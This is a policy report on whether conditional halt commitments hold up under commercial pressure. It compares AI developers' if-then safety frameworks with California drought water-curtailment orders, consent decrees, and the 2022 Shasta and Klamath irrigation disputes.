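# Whether Conditional Halt Commitments Hold Up Under Commercial Pressure

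## Conditional halt commitments and the cost of keeping them

A conditional halt commitment is a promise or rule, fixed in advance, that an operator will stop an activity if a stated condition is met. The operator might be a farmer who pumps from a river, a manufacturer, a bank, or a company that trains AI models. Such commitments are easy to agree on because work goes on as before, at little initial cost to the operator, and the public is assured that it will stop if it becomes dangerous. The main cost comes later, if the operator has to stop, which may be just when the activity is earning most. Several AI developers have promised since 2023 to pause under stated conditions. Water users, factories and banks have been subject to comparable rules for much longer, and their record gives some idea of what to expect.

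Suppose a chemical plant agrees to shut a production line whenever the air at its fence contains more than a set amount of benzene. A reading above the limit is the trigger, and it matters a good deal whether the plant's own engineer or a visiting inspector takes the reading. The agreement must also settle what stops (the one line or the whole plant) and the exit condition, which must be met before the line may run again, such as a week of clean readings. It needs a sanction for running the line anyway. It must also settle who may change the agreement, because a strict limit does little if the plant can raise it on the day a reading exceeds it. Some commitments also contain an escape clause, which lets the operator carry on despite the trigger, for example because a competitor has not stopped.

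### An AI version

When an AI developer makes a conditional halt commitment, it is usually called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay release or further development until it does.

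Karnofsky's worked example concerns a model that could replace a human expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development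 when the warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire. The pause can end once the protections work.

Measuring this trigger is much harder than reading a benzene monitor. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and ask them to build a weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers can instead set volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of a future model and see where the expert's advice helps most. The most common tests, such as questions on biology and chemistry, are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, although a poor score can mislead if the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is close, since it may have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer,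 so that the duty to act begins when tests indicate that the tripwire is near. These methods all require judgement, and whoever makes those judgements has considerable power over whether a halt ever begins.

The example gives less detail on enforcement. Karnofsky mentions telling the board and staff about key decisions and hiring outside auditors, but expects that if-then commitments will need regulation behind them in the long run. He thinks voluntary ones will not "stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities". He also accepts that early commitments may include an escape clause that applies when a developer outside the arrangement is close to building a more capable model. The clause is understandable, since a pause by careful developers could give careless ones the lead, but it also means that the commitment may lapse just when competitive pressure tests it.

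Companies published the first policies of this kind in late 2023, and the programme of Britain's AI safety summit that November included "responsible capability scaling". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers signed commitments to publish such policies, now usually called safety frameworks. Under the Seoul text, developers undertake not to develop or deploy a model at all if no protection can keep a risk below the threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. At the highest level of danger, some of these frameworks require development to stop, while others call for further review or senior sign-off.

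### Why a sincere promise may fail

An operator can make a conditional halt commitment sincerely and still break it, because the plan that is best to announce in advance is often no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never pay for dams or levees there, and people would stay away if they believed it. But they expect that once houses are there, the government will have good reason to protect them, so they build, and the government protects the houses.

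The Nobel committee's account of this work, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), describes the problem using two periods. In the first, people make decisions based on what they expect the government to do in the second. A government that could bind itself in the first period would consider how its future policy affects those decisions, but one that chooses in the second period has no reason to, because the decisions have already been made. The best policy therefore generally differs between the two cases, and people who understand this will not believe a government that announces the first policy without binding itself to it. The problem can arise even if the government acts in good faith, its aims stay the same and nothing unexpected happens.

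The same logic applies fairly well to a company that promises to pause. Much of the promise's value comes early, when it reassures customers, regulators and prospective staff. By the time the trigger arrives, they have signed their contracts, held off on new rules or taken the job. The company already has these benefits, so pausing mostly has downsides. The analogy is imperfect, because a company will usually want people to believe its next promise too. A company may also fail to pause simply because it underestimated how much money would be at stake.

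Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules that are hard to change. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* (2003) explains that a rule can set different responses to different circumstances in advance, as a conditional halt commitment does. But rigid rules leave little room to respond to surprises. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), later reformers therefore concentrated on institutions, and several countries handed monetary policy to independent central banks with a set goal for prices. The equivalent for a halt commitment is to let someone other than the operator judge whether the trigger has been met and amend the rule.

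### When stopping pays

A simple test shows what such arrangements have to achieve. An operator guided only by money stops only if

G < p × F + R

where G is what it gains by continuing instead of stopping, p is the chance that somebody sanctions it, F is the size of the sanction, and R is the loss of reputation and future business. Suppose that working through a required halt would earn a company $100 million. The fine for doing so is $200 million, but the company puts the chance of having to pay at one in four, so the expected fine is $50 million. It expects to lose another $30 million in business from customers who object. The total on the right is $80 million, and the company carries on. If the chance of a fine rose to one in two, the total would be $130 million and the company would stop. Doubling the fine would have the same effect on paper, provided that the company could pay it.

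The test is crude because it treats R as certain, although customers can punish only a breach they hear about. It also leaves out rivals and the harm the operator would suffer in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, include both in a model of two profit-seeking AI firms. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, both firms race, and lasting joint restraint is unstable when they start level. In a middle range, either racing or restraint can be stable, so much depends on what each firm expects of the other. If the risk is high, restraint is stable but all-out racing is not.

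So firms might hold back without a regulator if they believe the danger is great enough and threatens their own profits. In the test, this adds the firm's own expected loss to the right-hand side. But G changes too, because a firm that stops alone may lose its market to a rival that continues, and its pause adds little safety when the risk depends on whoever is in front. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, since a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before the other responds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which participants took account of their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A game among volunteers is weak evidence about company boards, but it suggests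 that a firm that is behind is less likely to hold back.

### Halts with the law behind them

A consent decree is a negotiated settlement of a lawsuit that a court approves and can enforce as its own order. The defendant accepts duties in exchange for an end to the case. Most decrees include stipulated penalties, which are sums agreed in advance for each breach, often charged by the day. A judge can also hold a defendant who breaks the decree in contempt and impose further remedies. *United States of America v. Alcoa, Inc.* (2008), a federal appeals decision by Judge Patrick Higginbotham, involved such a decree. Alcoa, an aluminium producer accused of breaching the Clean Air Act, could refit the old boilers at its Texas power plant, replace them, or shut them down. It chose to replace them, with penalties of $2,500 a day, or $5,000 a day into an escrow account, if it failed to start construction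 on schedule.

When the project ran late, Alcoa twice asked the trial court to change or reinterpret the deadlines, and the court refused both times. Alcoa then missed the date for starting up the new plant. The court held it in contempt and approved a deal with the government under which Alcoa and its partner paid about $1.8 million in penalties. Alcoa had to close the old boilers almost four months early and meet stricter emission limits where achievable, but it got roughly two and a half more years to open the replacement. Citizen groups argued that missing the deadline should have committed Alcoa to the shutdown option. The appeals court disagreed because the decree did not attach that consequence to a missed deadline. The ruling suggests that a court will not readily add a halt that the parties left out of their agreement.

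A defendant can also ask the court to change the decree. The US Supreme Court set out the modern standard in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), after a Boston sheriff bound to provide single cells asked to put two men in each of 197 of them because inmate numbers had exceeded forecasts. The party asking for new terms must show a significant change in facts or law, and those terms must fit that change. Showing that the decree is "no longer convenient to live with" is not enough. A party that clearly foresaw the difficulty and signed anyway carries a heavy burden of convincing the court that it agreed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply and still deserves relief. That burden would be a problem for most operators under a halt commitment, who know from the start that stopping will cost money. However, the Court wrote the standard for decrees that reform public institutions,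 and Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, reported that lower courts disagreed over how far it applied to other decrees.

A curtailment order tells holders of water rights to stop taking water when there is too little for everyone. In California, holders have a right to use water but don't own it, and their priority depends on the type and age of the right. The California State Water Board's *2022 Water Right Curtailments Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that the board's staff use river data and forecasts to compare expected supply with the needs of users and the environment. If supply falls short, the board orders the most junior holders to stop first, then more senior ones as needed. In 2022 an illegal diversion carried a fine of up to $1,000 a day plus $2,500 for each acre-foot taken (the water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot), and the board could refer a case to the Attorney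 General, who might win more in court. Curtailments end when there is enough water. The California State Water Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) for the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta promised updates at least weekly, with curtailments suspended in order of priority when significant rain was on the way. Holders could seek exceptions, for instance to meet minimum health and safety needs. Otherwise, a farmer might have to let water flow past the pump to a more senior user downstream.

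These two arrangements are useful comparisons because both can require a business to give up something profitable under terms it could read beforehand, and both leave a public record of what the business did next. The sanctions have a known price, so we can often put rough figures into the test above. The comparison is limited because a dry river is far easier to recognise than a dangerous model. The main difference, though, is that a public authority enforces both arrangements, while most AI commitments are voluntary. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that its maker either cannot abandon or can abandon only at significant cost. With no outside enforcer, p × F is close to zero, so a developer's pledge meets that definition only as far as breaking it would damage the developer's reputation and business. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues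 that even a company that sincerely wants to put safety first cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement, because its shareholders may press it to cut corners. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a developer has broken its pledge, since Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standard audits. In most cases the developer writes the trigger, runs the tests, decides when the exit condition is met, and can publish a new version of the policy.

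## California's drought curtailment orders

A Californian farmer who pumps from a river has much less control over a halt than an AI developer does. The State Water Resources Control Board decides when the river is too low, who must stop pumping, and when they may start again. It told thousands of water rights holders to stop in 2014 and 2015, and again in 2021 and 2022. Many never answered, a good number kept pumping, and the board often could not tell which of those were entitled to do so.

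### How the board decides who must stop

Most of the water that Californians take from rivers is covered by two kinds of right. A riparian right comes with land that touches a river and lets the owner use the river's natural flow on that land. An appropriative right lets its holder use water elsewhere or store it. Riparian users generally come first and share any shortage among themselves. Appropriators come next, oldest right first. New appropriative rights have required a state permit since December 1914. Older, "pre-1914" rights never did, which later caused the board trouble in court.

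Staff compare expected supply with demand by working down this order until the water runs out. Suppose a river can supply 100 units in July. Riparian users and the oldest appropriators need 70, holders of rights from 1903 to 1914 need 20, and everyone junior to them needs 60. That leaves 10 units for the junior users, so most of them must stop diverting water. If the river can supply only 80 units, all the junior users must stop, and the 1903–1914 group must give up half its water.

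The State Water Resources Control Board's *Consideration of a Proposed Resolution Re-adopting a Drought Emergency Regulation* (2016) explains that the estimates of both water supply and demand were rough. State forecasters publish several estimates of river flow, including a cautious one that the actual flow should meet or exceed nine times in ten. The demand figures came from water users' own reports, which riparian and pre-1914 users had to file only every three years. Staff corrected obvious mistakes, such as counting the same water under two rights. The board therefore decided when to order curtailments but relied on the water users for much of the data.

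In 2015 the board sent its first notices in late April and early May, to holders of post-1914 rights on the San Joaquin and Sacramento rivers. On 12 June it added rights dating from 1903 to 1914, and two weeks later it added some older rights on the upper San Joaquin and its tributaries. Recipients had to immediately stop taking water under the named right. Within seven days they had to complete an online form confirming, under penalty of perjury, that they had stopped. The board lifted the restrictions in stages between September and November.

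### Who replied and who stopped

By late June 2015 the board had issued 9,112 orders and received 2,814 replies, or 31 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most water rights holders facing cuts miss state compliance deadline*. CapRadio, a Sacramento public radio station, reported that 31 percent of holders had complied. But the forms showed only who had done the paperwork, and KCRW's *State isn't sure who's on board with new water rules* reported that officials did not know whether the others were ignoring the orders or had simply not filed. Large users were much more likely to reply, so the replies covered 78 percent of water demand. David Aladjem, a water rights lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times that small farmers were often bad at paperwork, and he expected more than 90 percent of holders to comply. Some holders also had tactical reasons not to reply. The manager of one irrigation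 district said that districts suing over the board's authority could hardly certify that they were obeying it.

Returning a form did not prove that a holder had stopped taking water, either. In 2014 the board sent 9,463 notices and got forms back for 38 percent of them. These covered about 84 percent of the rights by face value, the maximum amount of water the rights allowed holders to take. Yet holders reported giving up only about 8.3 percent of face value. Most of those who replied said they also held an older right and kept taking water under it. The 8.3 percent figure is low, although it makes the result look worse than it was because users generally take far less than their maximum. For example, a farmer with a right to 100 acre-feet who normally takes 30 can give up only 30.

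Inspectors found much the same. They made about 950 visits in 2014 and roughly 1,200 in 2015, and many users claimed a riparian or pre-1914 right as grounds for continuing to take water. Often nobody had reported that right to the State Water Resources Control Board before. The board wrote in *Resolution No. 2015-0075* (2015) that the number of such claims suggested "accounting problems, failure to file claims, and/or falsification". Some had an innocent explanation, since a licence holder who could report all their water under the licence did not have to file a separate statement for an older right. Aladjem had cited the 2014 inspections as evidence that most people were abiding by the restrictions. That may be true, but a farmer who switched to a valid older right obeyed the notice without leaving any more water in the river.

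The State Water Resources Control Board got much better compliance when it demanded information under an emergency regulation that allowed fines of $500 a day for failing to answer. About 93 percent of the 1,064 holders of senior claims who received one such order responded. A smaller order, to 23 users on the San Joaquin, got at least partial compliance from about 67 percent. Board staff thought the threat of immediate enforcement was the likely reason. They are probably right, although the comparison overstates the fine's effect, because the larger order went to the users with the most demand, and big users had also been more likely to answer the ordinary notices. The monthly figures collected under the orders also let staff lift the 2015 restrictions earlier than they otherwise could have.

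Poor reporting also gave other users a reason to hold out. The general manager of the Oakdale Irrigation District, which held senior rights and was suing the board, asked why its farmers should give up any water before junior holders had confirmed that they had stopped. Oakdale had an obvious interest in making this complaint, but it is a reasonable one in any system where one user's restraint achieves little if the neighbours keep pumping, and the board did not have the data to answer it.

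### The West Side and Byron-Bethany cases

In early 2014, the legislature had raised the penalties for illegal diversion to as much as $1,000 a day plus $2,500 per acre-foot. The fines were for taking water without a right to it, and ignoring a curtailment notice was not itself an offence. So in 2015 the board could fine a user who kept diverting after a notice only if it proved that the user had no right to the water, although it could fine users for not answering its questions.

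The West Side Irrigation District and two Delta water agencies challenged the notices in court that summer. The board argued that it had merely informed people of a shortage and that the letters created no new liability. Judge Shelleyanne Chang of the Sacramento County Superior Court rejected this argument on 10 July in *West Side Irrigation District v. California State Water Resources Control Board* (2015). In the letters, the board had told recipients to "immediately stop diverting water" and required them to certify that they had. Chang found that this was a command, and that the board had violated the recipients' right to due process by issuing it without first giving them a hearing. She barred the board from acting against West Side or the agencies' landowners on the basis of the letters. The board could still bring a case under the Water Code on other grounds.

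Five days later the board withdrew the instruction to stop and told holders that they did not need to return the form. Courthouse News reported that the board sent revised, advisory letters to 4,600 farmers. The court accepted the new wording at the end of July. The halt order had become a warning that there was probably no water for the recipient, who could pump anyway and risk prosecution.

The board soon brought cases against two districts. It proposed a cease-and-desist order against West Side, whose right dated from 1916, after inspectors saw two of its pumps running in May. The other case was against the Byron-Bethany Irrigation District, which supplied about 160 growers and 15,000 residents of a planned community, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water board moves to dismiss record fine against irrigation district* (2016). Byron-Bethany's claim dated from May 1914, just before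 the cutoff. The board alleged that the district had pumped unlawfully from 13 to 25 June 2015 and proposed a record penalty of $1,553,250.

To win either case, the prosecutors had to show that no water had been available to these districts on the days in question. They relied on an analysis that staff had prepared as a forecasting tool, according to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Hearings Program* page. At the hearing in March 2016, the other side asked for dismissal as soon as the prosecutors had presented their evidence on water supply. The hearing officers found weaknesses in the calculations, and the board dismissed both cases that June. The draft ruling, in the board's *Consideration of a Proposed Order Dismissing the Administrative Civil Liability Complaint* (2016), maintained that the board had authority over pre-1914 users but found that the prosecutors had not proved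 their case. Byron-Bethany had faced the largest drought fine the board had ever proposed and paid nothing, so other users had good reason to take the threat of a fine less seriously.

The dispute over authority lasted until September 2022, when the California Court of Appeal ruled against the board in *California Water Curtailment Cases*. The board had relied on a section of the Water Code that treats unauthorised diversion as a trespass, and argued that anyone who took water out of turn was trespassing. The court found that the section did not let the board enforce the order of priority among holders of pre-1914 rights, which are older than the law behind that section. The board could still act against someone who claimed such a right invalidly or took more than it allowed, but it could not stop people from using valid pre-1914 rights simply because there was too little water.

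The judges added that the board could have adopted emergency regulations, which are available in a drought, last up to a year and can be renewed. These regulations can require users to stop taking water when none is available for their priority. If the board had adopted them in 2015, the orders "might well have been within its authority". The judges declined to speculate about why it had not. The board had used emergency powers to collect information but relied on a much weaker statute for the halt itself, so its failure was partly a matter of preparation.

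### The Delta orders of 2021 and 2022

In the next drought, the board adopted its regulation before sending orders. It approved emergency rules for the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta watershed on 3 August 2021, and on 20 August it sent orders to about 6,000 holders of nearly 17,000 water rights and claims, according to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Order Denying Reconsideration* (2023). About 4,500 holders had to stop diverting water at once, according to the board's *State Water Board Orders Delta Curtailments* (2021). Everyone who received an order had to certify online that they would comply, then follow a status list by email or on the board's website. Groups of users could also propose their own water-sharing agreements.

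This let the board start and end halts quickly. In September 2021 it suspended most of the restrictions on the Sacramento because water draining from rice fields had raised the supply, according to a later staff report (California Water Boards, 2022). From August 2022 it updated the list at least weekly for the rest of the year. In the Delta, it lifted all restrictions by 20 September, reimposed some for about a week in October, and then lifted them again. By mid-December it had suspended restrictions throughout the watershed, and after more rain it rescinded the orders in April 2023. Operators can accept a halt more easily when they can see that it will end as soon as the stated condition changes.

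Water users still disputed the trigger. Staff revised their method for comparing supply and demand seven times between May 2021 and June 2022, partly in response to users' comments. Two Delta water agencies objected that their landowners could never run short, because the tide always fills the channels. The board answered that the tide brings in seawater mixed with fresh water that had already flowed into the Delta from upstream, so the tide was not a separate supply. Accepting the agencies' argument would have let their landowners keep pumping in any drought.

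It is much less clear how many users stopped. The State Water Resources Control Board's page *Delta Watershed Curtailment Compliance and Responses, 2021-2023* now announces the end of the orders but gives no count of replies, breaches or fines. Switching between rights remained a problem. Michael George, the official who oversees water rights in the Delta, called it masking, according to Maven's Notebook's *Delta Watermaster* (2022). Users reported their water under a junior licence, then moved to a senior claim when the board curtailed the licence. A board investigation could neither confirm nor rule out unauthorised diversions in the Delta, where most users rely on plausible senior claims that no court has tested. The stronger regulation gave the board firmer grounds for ordering a halt but did little to establish who was exempt.

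### What satellites found in two valleys

The neighbouring Scott and Shasta valleys in California's far north provide better evidence. The trigger there is simpler because the board sets minimum river flows to protect fish and restricts pumping when a gauge shows flows below those minimums. The board issued its first orders there in September 2021, when the irrigation season was nearly over, so 2022 was the first proper test.

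In *Evaluating the hydrologic effects of the 2021–2022 Scott and Shasta irrigation curtailments*, Asarian (2023) used satellite temperature data instead of farmers' reports to estimate how much water crops consumed in 2020 and 2022. Crops cool as they give off water vapour, and satellites can detect the difference in temperature. Asarian then checked the estimates against river gauges. In the Shasta Valley, crops consumed substantially less water throughout the 2022 irrigation season than in 2020. From July to October, river flow rose by about as much as crop consumption fell, except for a period in late August when one group of irrigators openly violated the orders. In the Scott Valley, consumption hardly changed, and flow in the main river showed no clear gain.

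Asarian did this work for a tribal water quality consortium, which has a stake in river flows. But Asarian, Stanford, Murphy and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Pairing OpenET remotely sensed evapotranspiration with streamflow data*, a journal article that used statistical models to account for the weather. They suggest that crop types, reliance on wells and differences in regulation could explain the contrast. Most irrigation water in the Shasta Valley comes from streams, and a local watermaster shuts off junior users in most summers. Scott Valley farmers depend mainly on wells, and most had no meters. Shallow groundwater keeps some fields there naturally wet, so green crops do not prove a breach. Asarian still judged that farmers had probably irrigated many fields in violation of the orders.

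### A negotiated cut in place of a halt

The Scott Valley rules also let groundwater users avoid the halt. Under a local cooperative solution, a user could keep pumping by agreeing to use 30 percent less than in an earlier year, normally 2020. Forty-seven ranches had such agreements for 2022, and users had enrolled more than 90 percent of the valley's groundwater-irrigated land. In this report's terms, the option is an escape clause, though users had to give up some water to use it. It has advantages, because a farmer who can plan in spring for a smaller cut has less reason to resist than one who loses all water in July and may lose the crop.

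The 2022 agreements did not define groundwater use. A ranch could leave fields dry, plant a crop that needed less water or change its sprinkler nozzles, and the board gave each method equal credit. Some changes probably reduced consumption, while others, such as smaller nozzles that lose more water to the wind, may have increased it. Ranches mostly reported their own compliance, and nobody verified the baselines for their cuts. By Asarian's satellite estimates, none of the 47 ranches reduced consumption by 30 percent. The three largest reductions were 21, 20 and 14 percent. The ranch with the 21 percent reduction stopped irrigating after June, and the one with the 20 percent reduction left 30 percent of its usual land dry. Of the ten largest ranches, which had 65 percent of the land under agreements, only two cut consumption by at least 4 percent.

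The ranches had agreed to pump less, not to consume less, so these results do not prove that they broke their promises. A 30 percent fall in consumption is also a demanding standard. When the state paid three ranches to stop pumping from August 2021, consumption on their fields that month was only 17 percent below the average of earlier years. But the rules were meant to keep water in the river, and the agreements did not visibly do that. A voluntary scheme in the Delta in 2022 also fell short. Its organisers hoped that changes on 8,800 acres of farmland would save 22,000 acre-feet of water, but a later study estimated the saving at 3,300 to 5,500.

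The legislature raised the fines for breaking a curtailment order after the group of Shasta irrigators defied the board in August 2022. The fines can now reach $10,000 a day plus $3,000 per acre-foot. A 2025 law, Assembly Bill 263, also keeps the emergency rules for both valleys in force until 2031, or until permanent flow requirements replace them, so the board no longer has to renew the rules every year.

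The State Water Resources Control Board curtailed water rights again in 2026. The Scott River fell below its minimum flow on 21 May, and the board stopped all surface diversions that day. It relaxed the restrictions when rain raised the river, then reimposed them on 9 June. Its *Order Imposing Water Right Curtailment and Requiring Reporting for Groundwater Pumping* (2026) then required groundwater users to stop pumping, but the board suspended that order for anyone with an approved or pending cooperative solution.

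The terms are stricter than in 2022. Users had to apply by 15 April, before the river fell below its minimum, and the board can approve only plans that meet its metering and inspection requirements. Applicants must follow their plans while they wait for a decision. Anyone who pumps more than their plan allows violates the order, and if the board rejects a plan, the applicant must stop pumping at once. But a pending plan suspends the halt just as an approved one does, so a farmer can pump for part of the summer on terms the board has not accepted. When the order went out in June, staff were still reviewing applications and requesting changes to plans they could not approve.

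## Two irrigation groups that resisted halt orders in August 2022

Members of the Shasta River Water Association, which supplies about 80 ranchers and farmers, openly broke the Shasta Valley orders in August 2022. They told the state they would pump, pumped for eight days, and were fined $4,000. That same month, the Klamath Irrigation District in southern Oregon decided to defy a federal order to stop delivering water. It closed its canal a day later, after the government threatened to withhold $20 million in drought aid. The two groups had similar grievances, so the different sanctions probably explain much of why the district stopped sooner.

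### Eight days of pumping on the Shasta

The association may take up to 42 cubic feet of water per second from the river between April and October, under a right dating from November 1912. One cubic foot per second is about two acre-feet a day. The State Water Resources Control Board required a flow of at least 50 cubic feet per second at the Yreka gauge, mainly to protect young salmon, which need cool water. When the flow stayed below that level, the board extended the halt from the most junior users to holders of rights dating back to 1885.

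Flow data in the California Fisheries Blog's *Update on Shasta River* (2022) suggest that the ranchers complied for most of the summer. On 5 August the association petitioned for extra water for livestock. It had received no answer by 17 August, when it told the board in writing that it would divert water for irrigation, livestock, trees and fire suppression. It turned on the pumps that night.

Inspectors arrived the next day and saw water running through the ditches to several properties, according to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Administrative Civil Liability Complaint* of November 2022. Three of the association's directors told them it was taking about 30 cubic feet per second, although it had no working flow meter. The directors said they would try to leave 20 to 25 in the river, at most half the required minimum. By then the flow at Yreka had dropped from 46.8 to about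 18, and later it fell as low as 12.2. The board sent a violation notice on the day of the inspection and a draft cease-and-desist order the day after. The directors said they would continue as long as their members asked for water, and they kept the pumps running until 24 August.

Other irrigators may also have pumped water. The California Fisheries Blog noted that flow fell by about 20 cubic feet per second at an upstream gauge but by about 30 at Yreka, and that both gauges recovered a week later. It concluded that ranchers outside the association had also started pumping and then stopped. This is plausible but uncertain, because the association's directors had put its own pumping at 30 cubic feet per second.

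### A fine of $50 per ranch

The board could fine the association $500 for each day it broke the emergency regulation. For eight days, the fine came to $4,000, or about $50 for each of the 80 or so members. At 30 cubic feet per second, the association would have taken about 476 acre-feet in that time, so the fine was roughly $8 per acre-foot.

The members had been paying to truck in water and to buy hay to replace dried-out pasture. Nobody published a total for these costs, but any rancher who saved more than $50 came out ahead by breaking the order. Rick Lemos, a director, told CalMatters, a California politics news site, that breaking the order "was the cheapest way I could have got by". Julé Rizzardo, the board's head of enforcement, largely agreed, saying that the economic gains from violating an order could be "greater than the potential penalties available to us".

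The ranchers had announced the breach in writing, so they were almost certain to be sanctioned, but the fine was far too small to outweigh what they gained. Better monitoring would not have changed the result.

Breaking a cease-and-desist order during a drought emergency carried a much larger penalty, up to $10,000 a day, but only once the order was final, and the association first had 20 days to request a hearing. The State Water Resources Control Board issued the draft on 19 August, and its *Cease and Desist Order* (2022) became final on 12 September, 19 days after the pumping had ended. Lemos said the ranchers knew the higher fine was coming and "that's why we pumped the water before it happened". The prospect of that fine may have kept the breach short, but the waiting period also gave the ranchers time to get their water while only the lower fine applied.

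Lemos was surprised that the state had not obtained an injunction to shut off the pumps. The law cited in the order lets the Attorney General seek one when someone disobeys a cease-and-desist order, so an injunction also depended on having a final order. The separate fines for illegal diversion were probably unavailable too, because the trespass law did not let the board curtail valid pre-1914 rights like the association's.

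### Thirsty cattle and a slow petition

The ranchers had a serious grievance because the ponds where their cattle drink, which irrigation canals normally fill, had nearly dried up. In the Sierra Club's *River Rights Gone Wrong in California*, Lemos described cows stuck in the muddy bottom of a pond and said the state had never completely halted diversions from the river since 1912. Lemos had to sell part of the herd. Jim Scala, the association's president, faced selling half of his, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Ranchers, tribes, state officials clash over Shasta River water*.

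The State Water Resources Control Board was also slow to consider the association's request for relief. The association had asked for one cubic foot per second for about 5,000 adult cattle and some other animals. The board partly approved the petition on 21 September, nearly seven weeks after receiving it, and allowed 0.24 cubic feet per second. That is about 31 gallons a day for each adult cow or bull, but approval that late is little use to animals whose ponds are empty. The board's paperwork was careless, too. In one paragraph of its order, the board accused the association of not submitting the forms for an exception, but in a footnote it acknowledged that staff were reviewing the association's petition.

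Still, the petition does not justify what the ranchers did. They took about 30 times as much water as they had requested for livestock, and 125 times as much as the board eventually allowed. Refilling dry ponds takes more water than keeping them full, but the directors told inspectors that they were using the water for irrigation, and the rules allowed no exception for that.

Their pumping also harmed others. Users with older rights were under orders to leave their water in the river, and a mudslide had recently killed large numbers of fish in the Klamath, which the Shasta feeds. Arron Hockaday, a council member of the Karuk Tribe, which depends on the salmon, told CalMatters that the fine showed local irrigators that nothing would happen to them. Scala wanted to fight even the $4,000 in court, because paying would look like an admission of guilt. But the association did not ask for a hearing,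 and the State Water Resources Control Board's *Administrative Civil Liability Order* (2022) imposed the fine on 2 December.

### The Klamath Irrigation District gives way

The Klamath Irrigation District runs the A Canal, which carries water from Upper Klamath Lake to farms near the Oregon–California border. The canal is part of the Klamath Project, a federal canal system managed by the US Bureau of Reclamation. The bureau must keep enough water in the lake and the river below it for endangered fish. In 2021 it supplied the farms with no water.

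The district's members were ready for a confrontation well before August. In March 2022, 319 of 377 voters wanted the district to try to deliver water even if doing so would likely complicate their federal drought funding, according to Water News Network's *Klamath Irrigators Vote for Water Deliveries* (2022). In April, the bureau warned that only districts that followed its plan would qualify for the aid, the Los Angeles Times reported in *As drought persists, government says Klamath farmers will be allocated limited water* (2022).

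The bureau initially allowed the farms 50,000 acre-feet, about 15 percent of full demand, and raised this to 82,253 after a wet spring. On 19 August it announced that the supply had run out and ordered districts to stop at once. Capital Press' *Klamath district complies with water shutoff after feds threaten funding* (2022) gives the sequence that followed:

- On 22 August, the district's board authorised its manager, Gene Souza, to keep operating, on the grounds that the bureau had given no legal justification for the halt.
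- Later that day, the bureau wrote that unless the district reversed course, all the land it served would lose access to $20 million in emergency drought aid. This included land in seven other districts and companies, and land belonging to almost 100 individuals who received water through its canals.
- On 23 August, the board held an emergency meeting and decided to close the canal.

The Associated Press' *Oregon officials defy order to halt farm water delivery* reported that the district planned to defy the order, but this was out of date almost immediately. The district complied under protest about four days after the order but only one day after the threat. Western Water's *Klamath Irrigation District shuts down water deliveries* (2022) quotes a letter dated 23 August in which Souza asked for the legal basis of the shutdown and called the bureau's decisions unlawful and arbitrary.

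Stopping was expensive for the farmers. The manager of a neighbouring district said that potatoes and onions would produce almost nothing without water to the end of the season. Souza had told OPB (2022), Oregon's public broadcaster, that drought aid was only a fraction of what farming would bring in. But the bureau's threat involved 5,000 times as much money as the $4,000 Shasta fine. The bureau made the threat within hours of the district's vote, while California's state board took more than three months to impose the Shasta fine.

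The threat to the neighbours may have mattered even more. Souza said the district would have held firm if only its own aid had been at stake, and called the government's approach "bully tactics". We can't test that claim, but it fits the March vote and the defiance that followed the April warning. However, the August letter was also more specific and urgent, so the threat to the neighbours may not have been the only reason for the reversal. The tactic was harsh because people who had obeyed the rules faced losses for a decision they did not make.

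The district also had a reasonable complaint about the trigger. Federal rules set a minimum lake level of 4,138 feet above sea level. The bureau added a safety margin that brought the limit to 4,138.15 feet, then later raised it to 4,138.62. Paul Simmons, who led an association of water users, estimated that this put nearly 45,000 acre-feet off limits, more than half of what the farms received that season. The bureau had a legal duty to protect the fish and may have needed a bigger margin. But farmers had planned their crops around the earlier figures, and an operator has more reason to resist a halt when the authority changes the trigger partway through the season.

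### What Assembly Bill 460 changed

The Shasta fine led to widespread calls for tougher enforcement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New California water measure aims to crack down on violators* (2024). Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 460 in February 2023. It became law in September 2024 and took effect the following January.

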